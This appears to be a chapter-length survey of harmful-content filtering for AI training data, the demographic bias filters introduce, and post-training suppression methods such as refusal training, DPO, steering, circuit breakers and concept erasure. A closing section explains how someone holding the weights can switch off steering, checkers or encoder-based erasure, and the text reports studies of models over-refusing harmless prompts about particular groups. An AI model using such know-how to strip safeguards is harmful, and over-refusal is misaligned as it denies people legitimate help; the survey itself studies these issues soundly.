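Keywords work best for a subject with its own vocabulary. A threat or a racist joke may contain no unusual words, and many words on lists of obscenities have innocent uses. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found that the word "bitch" appeared often in a collection of historical newspapers and always referred to a dog or another animal.

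Maini and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the text as a whole. Their scale runs from 0 for text suitable for everyone, including children, to 5 for hate speech, violent threats and instructions for illegal acts. Mild profanity scores 1, stereotypes and non-graphic sexual content score 3, and slurs and extremist beliefs score 4. Each page gets the highest score that any part of it warrants.

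Two programs score each page, and the page gets the higher score. One is a language model with seven billion parameters, which receives the written scale as instructions. The other is a much smaller classifier trained on pages that a GPT-4 model had scored. On about 3,000 test pages, the small classifier alone gave a score of 1 or more to 77% of the unsafe pages and 7.5% of the safe ones. Using the higher score raised the share of unsafe pages flagged to 95%, but also flagged 26% of the safe pages. Maini and colleagues accepted these false positives because they wanted as little harmful text as possible in the data they treated as safe.

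A graded scale lets the developer treat flagged pages differently depending on their scores. Most of the safe pages that the combined system flagged scored only 1 or 2. By the published counts, deleting only pages that scored at least 3 would have removed 4% of the safe pages and 87% of the pages with a reference score of at least 3. But the reference scores came from GPT-4o-mini, another language model, so these figures measure agreement between programs more than accuracy.

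Language models can also judge harm poorly. Maini and colleagues rejected one model that gave a harm score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, apparently because the article mentioned the Earth burning up and the sun's radiation. Another model gave a 3 to Christmas worksheets for kindergarten and listed "illegal activity" as the reason.

Scoring every page with a language model can take more compute than training a small model. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Reading with the seven-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 14 billion operations per token, while training Maini and colleagues' own 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 10 billion. If the model being trained were a hundred times larger, the same scoring would add little more than 1% to the training compute.

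A developer can save most of the time it takes to run a large model on every text by using that model only to label training examples for a small one. Arnett and colleagues trained a classifier on labels from Llama 3.1. The classifier scored 100,000 texts in 5 minutes, while Llama took 205.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

These filters keep or discard whole documents. If a long article about farming contains one paragraph on treating infections, a filter for medical knowledge has to discard the article or keep the paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in January 2026, describes a way to remove only the paragraph. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove a model's medical knowledge without damaging its knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

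A classifier marks each token as medical or not, and training then minimises

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. This is the usual training formula without the terms for medical tokens. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context for later words, but training does not reward it for predicting them. In the other, called removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a blank marker. Removal hides the material completely but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

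Hardly any text has been labelled word by word, so the researchers made their own labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

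With these labels, the researchers trained a classifier that reads the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The classifier has to process the entire corpus, but it is built on a model of only 224 million parameters, and they estimate that running it takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. It disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. The researchers found that even a poor classifier could make an effective filter if they set the threshold very low, because a large enough model could learn the harmless subjects from the text that remained. However, stricter filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

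In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same reduction in medical ability. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) compared the two methods in models of about a billion parameters, filtering 20% of the tokens each time. It measured how much each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions rose compared with an unfiltered model, where a larger rise means less ability. Token filtering raised medical loss by 3.04 and biology loss by 1.01, while document filtering raised them by 1.27 and 0.44. Token filtering therefore removed much more medical ability, but with both methods medical loss rose about three times as much as biology loss. Token filtering also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, while document filtering made them slightly better.

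This means that a developer who switches to token filtering and removes the same amount of text should expect more damage to neighbouring subjects. The finding is consistent with the January result, which compared the methods at equal medical loss. A document filter would have had to discard more than 20% of the text to remove as much medical ability.

Token filtering probably has less to offer against abuse, because an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words.

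### Where definitions fail

A classifier learns from labels that depend on someone's definition of harm. Medical, artistic, historical and educational material complicates that definition because it often shows or describes the same things as harmful material. A photograph of an operation, for example, may look much like one of a stabbing. A specification can exempt operations and works of art, but the classifier learns the exemption imperfectly and may give such pictures middling scores, in which case a threshold that favours recall discards them.

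Two reasonable definitions of harmful text can classify the same passage in opposite ways. On Maini and colleagues' scale, a brief mention of self-harm, weapons or crime scores 3, so a leaflet for people with suicidal thoughts could score as badly as a page of ethnic stereotypes. Arnett and colleagues, whose data came mostly from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers, gave a score of 0 to text that mentions violence or stereotypes objectively.

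The researchers needed their own definition of toxicity because an existing classifier, trained on modern web text, failed on old documents. It tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters and gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". Their replacement also has weaknesses. People annotated only 15 passages, which the researchers used to choose and instruct a language model that then labelled two million more. That model was very sensitive to any description of violence. The researchers set lenient thresholds to allow for such mistakes. Their classifier gives a text from 0 to 3 points in each of five categories, and they treat the text as seriously toxic only if the total is at least 7.

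Filters are often less reliable outside English, where labelled examples and word lists are scarcer. *SITO* (2026) reports a test of a commercial service that screens text for fraud and other harms in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Some of the harmless test messages differed from a harmful one by only a few words. The service wrongly flagged 3 of 111 such messages in English (3%) and 7 of 36 in Ukrainian (19%), though these samples are small.

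In the same test, the service flagged none of 133 educational texts, which gives some reason for optimism about such material. It had more trouble when a small detail determined whether a text was harmful. A pretraining filter may have even less context, because it usually has no information about who wrote a document or for whom. A table of lethal doses could come from a hospital manual or a guide to poisoning. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier splits long documents into pieces and removes the whole document if any piece scores too high, so one ambiguous table could cause it to remove the entire manual.

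Developers can write a separate definition for each kind of harm, as OpenAI did with its narrower filters for DALL·E 3, but this is not yet standard practice. In November 2026, Reflection AI still listed detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues used a language model with eight billion parameters to rewrite harmful text while keeping its information. The model turned pages with scores from 1 to 3 into podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations for middle-school students. They instructed it to write sentences that would be safe even out of context.

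For each page with a score of 4 or 5, they instead had a language model write a dialogue in which one person makes a harmful request based on the page and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then had a model turn such dialogues into short educational articles.

It was difficult to make the text safe without losing the facts. Early instructions produced text so sanitised that it often left out important details, and the final instructions do not entirely prevent this. One original text is an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and it mentions three Black victims. In the published part of the rewritten version, a parent tells a child about racism and "very hurtful things" but does not mention the town, the year or the number of victims.

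Arnett and colleagues had a practical reason to rewrite toxic text, since digitised public-domain text is scarce and they needed to keep most of it. They leave text with low scores alone, have Llama 3.1 write a content warning for mildly toxic text, and have it reword the most toxic text in the original language and style. They don't include the classifier's reason for flagging a text in the prompt, and Llama returns the text unchanged if it detects nothing toxic. Rewriting can therefore save text that was flagged by mistake, which deletion would have lost.

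Rewriting text takes much more computation than deleting it. Maini and colleagues' rewritten collection contains over 100 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, generating those tokens took more computation than training the team's 1.7-billion-parameter model on them once.

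## Measuring and correcting the demographic bias a filter adds

A filter may remove more material about one group of people than about another, which changes the mix of people in the training data. The best-documented case is the sexual-content filter, which tends to remove more pictures of women than of men.

### Why the losses are uneven

OpenAI suggests two causes of this bias. The dataset may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifier's training, or the definition of sexual content behind it, may also lead it to flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men.

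Suppose a dataset contains a million pictures of women, 8% of them sexual, and a million pictures of men, 3% of them sexual. A perfect filter removes 80,000 pictures of women and 30,000 of men. A filter that also wrongly flags 6% of the harmless pictures of women and 3% of the harmless pictures of men removes another 55,200 and 29,100. In total, it removes 13.5% of the pictures of women and 5.9% of the pictures of men. A better classifier could keep the harmless pictures, but the filter would still remove 80,000 pictures of women and 30,000 of men unless the developer kept some sexual images.

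There is evidence for both causes. Birhane and colleagues found pornography in LAION-400M under words such as "Latina" and "nun", which supports the explanation based on the data. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more mistakes on younger people and people with lighter skin. According to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), some early nudity detectors simply measured how much of a picture was skin, which made them sensitive to lighting and skin colour. Such a detector would presumably also flag more pictures of any group whose ordinary clothes show more skin.

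### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI noticed the added bias while checking that its filters worked. It trained two versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women, while the filtered model generated almost only images of men.

OpenAI then counted selected words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters used only the pictures as input, so any change in the captions came from the pictures they had removed. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. Counting took a few minutes and did not require training another model, so a developer can repeat this test whenever it changes a filter.

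By these figures, the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 8.5%, which seems too little to explain why nearly every chief executive in the generated images was male. The filter may have removed a larger share of images of women in business settings than of images of women in general, or the image model may have exaggerated a majority in its training data. Word counts are also imperfect, since a caption may say "bride" or "actress", or not mention the person at all.

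### Deriving the weights

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the remaining pictures count more in training. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. The remaining data is two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Multiplying the training loss on each dog photograph by 2 restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing the model each one twice.

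Nobody has to choose the categories by hand. Let q(x) be the probability of drawing picture x from the unfiltered data, and p(x) the probability of drawing it from the filtered data. Training on the filtered data should give each kind of picture the influence it had before, so the weight w(x) has to satisfy

w(x) · p(x) = q(x), or w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

These probabilities are impractical to calculate directly for photographs, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI drew pictures equally from the two datasets and trained a classifier to predict which dataset each came from. With equal sampling, Bayes' rule gives

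P(unfiltered | x) = q(x) / (q(x) + p(x))

P(filtered | x) = p(x) / (q(x) + p(x))

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the denominators, so

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data. The classifier should therefore give a dog a 60% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, which gives the dog a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Cats went from 1/2 to 2/3, so their weight is 0.75. A dog counts twice as much as a cat, as intended. A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4.

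The method works only if the classifier is imprecise. If the filter keeps 95% of the pictures, each picture it keeps is in both datasets and has an exact ratio q(x)/p(x) of 0.95. A classifier that learned the filter's rule perfectly would give all these pictures the same weight and would not correct the bias. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but not predict whether the filter would remove a particular picture.

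OpenAI fine-tuned its filtered model with these weights, and on the prompts that had shown bias, the results became much more like those of the unfiltered model. OpenAI also repeated the word count, this time multiplying each word by the weight of its picture. Of the words "man" and "woman", one now appeared about 1% less often than before filtering and the other about 1% more often. It is unclear which was which, because this passage of OpenAI's post gives the earlier reductions in the opposite order from the rest of the post. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies.

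### What reweighting cannot fix

OpenAI meant the weights only to undo the filter's effect. Its unfiltered model already generated more images of men than of women as chief executives, and a perfectly reweighted model would do the same.

Weighting also cannot restore missing pictures. If the filter had removed every dog photograph, there would be none left to weight. Even in OpenAI's example, the model trains on only a quarter of the original dog photographs, so it learns from less variety. Similarly, giving more weight to pictures of women in offices would not teach a model what breastfeeding looks like if the filter had discarded every picture of it.

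Very large weights might also make a model reproduce training images, since weighting an image heavily is like repeating it in the data. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly, and that all of these images had near-duplicates in the data.

The correction may also partly counteract the filter. The remaining pictures that look most like the removed ones get the highest weights, so a swimsuit photograph that narrowly passed the filter may count more than a portrait of a woman at work. The weighted training data would then have the right proportion of women, but too many of them in suggestive pictures.

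### DALL·E 3's looser filters

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones. This can keep harmless pictures of women in the data, which reweighting cannot do, but it also lets in more borderline material.

OpenAI does not report how much loosening the filters reduced the bias against women. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in the generated pictures were mostly white, young and female. The looser filters may not be the reason this differs so much from the almost all-male executives, because trial users chose their own subjects and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, filled in details when requests were vague. The early model also sometimes drew suggestive pictures, especially of women, in response to harmless prompts.

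OpenAI dealt with the remaining imbalance after training by instructing ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people when a user had not specified who should appear. This offset some of the bias without changing the training data, but early versions sometimes added people to scenes where the user had not asked for any.

### Image filters that do not look for harm

Filters with other purposes can also skew a dataset, including the CLIP filter that LAION used to check that pictures matched their captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this method on 12.8 million captioned pictures from CommonPool, the raw dataset of the DataComp research benchmark. They kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as DataComp's creators had done.

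Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to study about 11,000 pictures from a sample, each showing one face. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. These figures imply that about 29% of the male faces and 25% of the female ones passed the filter. With a second method of estimating gender, the gap was slightly smaller, at 28% and 25%.

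Among people who appeared to be under 20, the filter kept a larger share of girls and young women than of boys and young men. Above that age, it kept a larger share of men than of women. It was much less likely to keep captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" than captions with other identity words. It was also less likely to keep web addresses from non-Western countries than Western ones.

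Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups with fewer pictures in the raw data often lost a larger share of them. Race was an exception. White faces made up two-thirds of the total, but faces that their method grouped as Black passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. The audit cannot show that CLIP rejected pictures because of who was in them, since some groups may, for example, appear more often on websites with careful captions.

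Captions mentioning "woman" or "women" passed the filter 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate, probably partly because CLIP favours English captions. Their share of the dataset therefore doubled, while the share of female faces fell. A developer who checks only captions could miss a loss of women from the pictures, especially without comparing "woman" with "man".

### People and dialects lost from text

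In text, the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the filter. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to English pages from Common Crawl. They identified about 128,000 mentions of named people per sample and used public databases to look up each person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

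| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list, mainly sexual | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list, mainly slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
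| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The sexual word list removed nearly twice as large a share of women as of men. Some of this difference reflects the content of the pages. Among the Western women removed by this list and the other harm filters, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common in the unfiltered data. Perspective, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, removed similar shares of each group at the threshold used here.

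The quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted collection, removed far more text and affected men more. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By the published figures, the sexual word list would reduce this to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. The imbalance in the original text is therefore much larger than the change from any of these harm filters. But the study covers only people notable enough to be in the databases, and an overall percentage can change little even when a filter removes nearly all text about a smaller group.

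In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to filter C4 at three thresholds, keeping 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version. They then compared each model's loss on text about or by different groups with the loss of a model trained on all of C4.

The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased the loss more on the sentences about female actors. Among the ethnic groups, the loss increased most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also increased the loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. African-American English was already rare, making up only 0.07% of C4's documents.

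These filters were much stricter than Stranisci and Hardmeier's use of Perspective, which removed about 0.1% of the mentions, so ordinary filtering may cause less damage. Filtering also benefited users of the dialect. When human raters judged the models' continuations of tweets, the strictest filter lowered the average toxicity score from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. With only 100 samples per condition, the difference between the dialects is uncertain.

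### Whether suppression treats groups more equally

Suppression leaves the original text in the pretraining data, but it can introduce the same bias if it relies on similar classifiers or labels. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The suppression methods they used included fine-tuning the model on non-toxic comments, steering it away from toxic words as it wrote, and generating ten replies and keeping the least toxic.

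The effect was measured with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another steering method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

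Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments that all of the methods rely on. People unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention minorities in order to attack them. A classifier trained on such comments learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on the same comments would have the same fault.

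Choosing among finished replies can look fairer than it is when bias is measured by loss, so loss is a poor way to compare output filtering with pretraining filtering. Welbl and colleagues also tried this method, and loss rose by a similar small amount for every group, 0.09 to 0.13. But they proved that a filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by no more than −(ln ε)/n. Suppose a filter accepts only 1% of texts about women and all other texts. The loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046 per token, even though the model's output would contain far fewer texts about women.

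More recent studies test models with refusal training. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 21 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts on one test, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. This result of refusal training is avoidable. On another test of unnecessary refusals, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44% of prompts, compared with 4.22% for Llama-3-8B.

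Refusing more requests about a group means worse service when the requests are harmless, but it also reduces abuse of that group when they are harmful. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 abusive requests from an existing dataset, changing only the group named in each. The models they tested from Google, OpenAI and Meta refused more often when the target was Jewish, Muslim or Mexican than when it was Taoist, American or French. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender, while the others refused more requests targeting transgender people than requests targeting men or women.

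The most direct comparison is between pretraining filters and guardrails, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters and three guardrails on the same sentences from Common Crawl. One filter, the Shutterstock word list, flagged 61% of sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. The three guardrails flagged sentences mentioning women 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as those mentioning men. The word list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.6 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender), and the guardrails flagged them 1.5 to 1.8 times as often. The other three filters showed little difference between women and men, and none flagged transgender people more often.

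These percentages are far higher than they would be for ordinary text because they cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. This selection could also exaggerate or hide differences between groups. Two students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. But the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the programs disagreed, so the programs' usual error rates may be lower.

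Suppression therefore does not avoid demographic bias, and these studies do not show which approach produces less of it. But the bias from suppression is usually easier to correct, because a company can replace a guardrail or retrain a model's refusals without repeating pretraining. A model that has seen too little of a dialect has to be trained on more text in that dialect.

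## Suppressing harmful output after training

Developers can still change what a model produces after pretraining. Some methods alter the weights, some adjust the computation during generation, and some leave the model unchanged and inspect its inputs and outputs. Once other people have the weights, whether the suppression still works depends heavily on which kind of method the developer used.

### Refusal training

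The simplest method repeats the pretraining procedure on different text. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to predict the refusal. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, call the examples "instruction-refusal pairs". For a request x and a refusal with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, training lowers

L = −Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

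This is the pretraining formula, except that the sum covers only the tokens of the refusal. The harmful answer does not appear in the formula, so it becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one.

### Preference training

Preference training also uses the unwanted answer. For each prompt, the developer has two replies and a label for the better one, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal. The older approach trains a separate reward model on these labels and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed how to pursue the same objective without a reward model. For one pair of replies, the loss is

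L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

Here y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to reply y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training. Each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of one reply. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that a person would prefer y₊.

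The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference. A higher β keeps the model closer, because a smaller change in probabilities is enough to reach the same loss. At the start both fractions are 1, so σ is 0.5. To bring σ to 0.9, training has to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one by a factor of 9^(1/β). That factor is 81 if β is 0.5, but about 3.5 billion if β is 0.1. Spread over a reply of 100 tokens, the larger factor is only about a 25% increase per token.

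Each update aims to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two replies, it can fall even when the harmful answer becomes more likely, for example if the probability of a refusal rises tenfold while that of the harmful answer doubles. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that losses of this type often make both probabilities rise or fall together.

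### Steering activations

Steering leaves the weights as they are and changes the activations at every token the model generates. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with a medium-sized version of GPT-2. They took a collection of 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart from the model's activations. The classifier's weights form a vector W, which points roughly from harmless text towards toxic text. During generation, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of W from the activations x in the last layer:

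x → x − αW

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and DPO lowered it to 0.208. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on newer models, where steering was less effective. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering lowered the score from 0.496 to 0.335, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. A larger α removes more toxicity but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

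### Circuit breaking

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) observe that refusal training acts on the output, so the internal states that produce a harmful answer are still there if something gets the model past its refusal. Their method, circuit breaking, changes the weights so that these states no longer help the model continue the harmful answer. It has two training objectives, one for harmful text and one for harmless text.

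On harmful text, training lowers the rerouting loss

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

where h_old stands for the original model's activations on the text and h_new for those of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops the training from pushing any further once they reach a right angle. On harmless text, training lowers the retain loss

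L_retain = ‖h_old − h_new‖

which is the distance between the two sets of activations, so that the model goes on working as before. The total loss is a weighted sum. At first all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the two objectives count equally.

A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that need rerouting, so Zou and colleagues deleted the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful replies. They also added refusals to the harmless text so that the model would keep refusing. Llama-3-8B's compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 12.4% to 1.2%, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Schwinn (2024) concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that Zou and colleagues may have overestimated the method's resistance to attack.

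### Guidance and concept erasure in image models

Image generators already contain something similar to steering. In classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the noise in an unfinished picture twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε(no prompt) + α [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)], with α > 1

To suppress an unwanted concept, such as "nudity", the program also computes a prediction for that concept and moves away from it. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion both work this way. Strong guidance away from a concept somewhat reduces picture quality. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives Stable Diffusion a score of 14.50 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Safe Latent Diffusion scores 16.90 at its medium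 setting and 18.76 at its maximum.

Gandikota and colleagues train this reversed guidance into the weights, so that nobody has to apply it during generation. For an unfinished picture x at step t and a concept c, the training target is

ε_new(x, c, t) ← ε_old(x, t) − η [ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

The frozen original model makes all the predictions on the right-hand side. The bracketed term is how much its prediction changes when the prompt mentions the concept, and η sets how strongly to reverse that change. Suppose that for one pixel the original model predicts noise of 0.5 without a prompt and 0.8 with the prompt "nudity". With η = 1, the new model learns to predict 0.2 for the prompt "nudity", which moves the picture away from the concept.

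The method needs only the name of the concept to be removed, because the model generates its own unfinished pictures to train on. Training takes 1,000 steps with one picture each. The developer must choose which weights to train. Changing only the layers through which the prompt enters works well for removing an artist's style, which users normally request by name. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers, because a model may draw naked people even when the prompt does not mention nudity. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the number of pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134.

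Erasing a concept also damages others. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and had an image classifier identify the objects in each edited model's images. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing "French horn" almost completely succeeded, but accuracy on the other nine fell to 49.4%. Erasing "church" mostly removed crosses, and the classifier still recognised 54.2% of the churches.

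More recent work changes a smaller part of the model. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, train only the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. They pair each prompt that contains the concept with a harmless version, such as "a topless woman in garden" with "a woman in summer dress in garden". A second network tries to tell the two encodings apart, and the encoder learns to prevent it. The paper proves that

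risk(concept prompts) ≤ risk(harmless prompts) + d/2

where risk is the probability of drawing the concept and d measures how well the best available classifier could separate the two kinds of encoding. If no classifier can separate them, a prompt for the concept is no more dangerous than a harmless one. The guarantee is an average over the type of prompt considered, so it doesn't cover an unusual prompt that someone has designed to get round it. Training takes seconds, and the method also works on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

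### Checking prompts and finished pictures

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a separate screening program, or checker, that turned explicit pictures black. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a particular weakness of prompt checkers for image models. They generated 8,015 pictures from four sets of prompts, and three people judged whether each picture showed nudity, violence or horror.

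The prompt set with the most offensive wording, taken from the message board 4chan, produced the lowest share of unsafe pictures, at 23%. Many of its prompts were opinions that described nothing to draw. In another set, only 1.5% of the prompts were highly toxic, but 41% of the pictures were unsafe. A checker that looks for offensive words would therefore block many harmless prompts and miss many that produce unsafe pictures. Checking the finished picture avoids this problem, although the classifier can still make mistakes.

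### What someone with the weights can switch off

| Method | What it changes | Can someone with the weights switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and DPO | The weights | No, but further training may undo it |
| Circuit breaking | The weights | No, but further training may undo it |
| Steering | Activations during generation | Yes, by skipping the subtraction |
| Guidance away from a concept | Noise predictions during generation | Yes, by removing the extra term |
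| Concept erasure in the image generator | The generator's weights | No, but further training may undo it |
| Concept erasure in the text encoder | The encoder's weights | Yes, by loading the original encoder if it is public |
| Checkers | Nothing in the model | Yes, by not running them |

Gandikota and colleagues say that users cannot circumvent their erasure even if they have the weights, so a developer can distribute the weights safely. This is true only in the sense that there is no separate filter to disable. If 1,000 training steps can remove a concept, a similar amount of training might well restore it. Some developers also publish the model from before suppression. Meta released Llama 2 both with and without safety training, so anyone who wanted a version that did not refuse could download the one without it.

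### Evidence that the ability survives

The idea that suppression leaves abilities in place comes mainly from 2023 and 2024 studies of small or older models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning. In one task, they took a model that could count the occurrences of one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. They arranged some of the training strings so that the two counts always differed by the same amount.

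A model could then get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant, without learning to count the new one. Fine-tuning often produced small additions like this, which are the "wrappers" mentioned earlier. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could restore the original ability. Language models trained on simple children's stories showed similar results. These experiments show that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, but a counting task is very different from a chatbot's refusal to write abuse.

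Lee and colleagues found vectors in GPT-2's weights that make swear words and insults more likely when the model activates them. After DPO, these vectors had hardly changed, and the old and new versions of every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The activations had shifted just enough that the model used the toxic vectors less. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating them.

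Yang and colleagues showed that this explanation was incomplete. In four models, they took the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity and set their activations to the values they had after DPO, leaving everything else unchanged. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small changes across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, which gave a small net shift away from toxicity.

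This corrects Lee and colleagues on where the change happens, but it supports their main conclusion. The vectors in these models' weights also had a similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO. Yang and colleagues matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama-3.1-8B by adjusting activations without training, although the adjusted model was worse than the DPO model at reproducing text from Wikipedia. Since small adjustments can imitate DPO's effect on toxicity, DPO probably doesn't delete much from the model.

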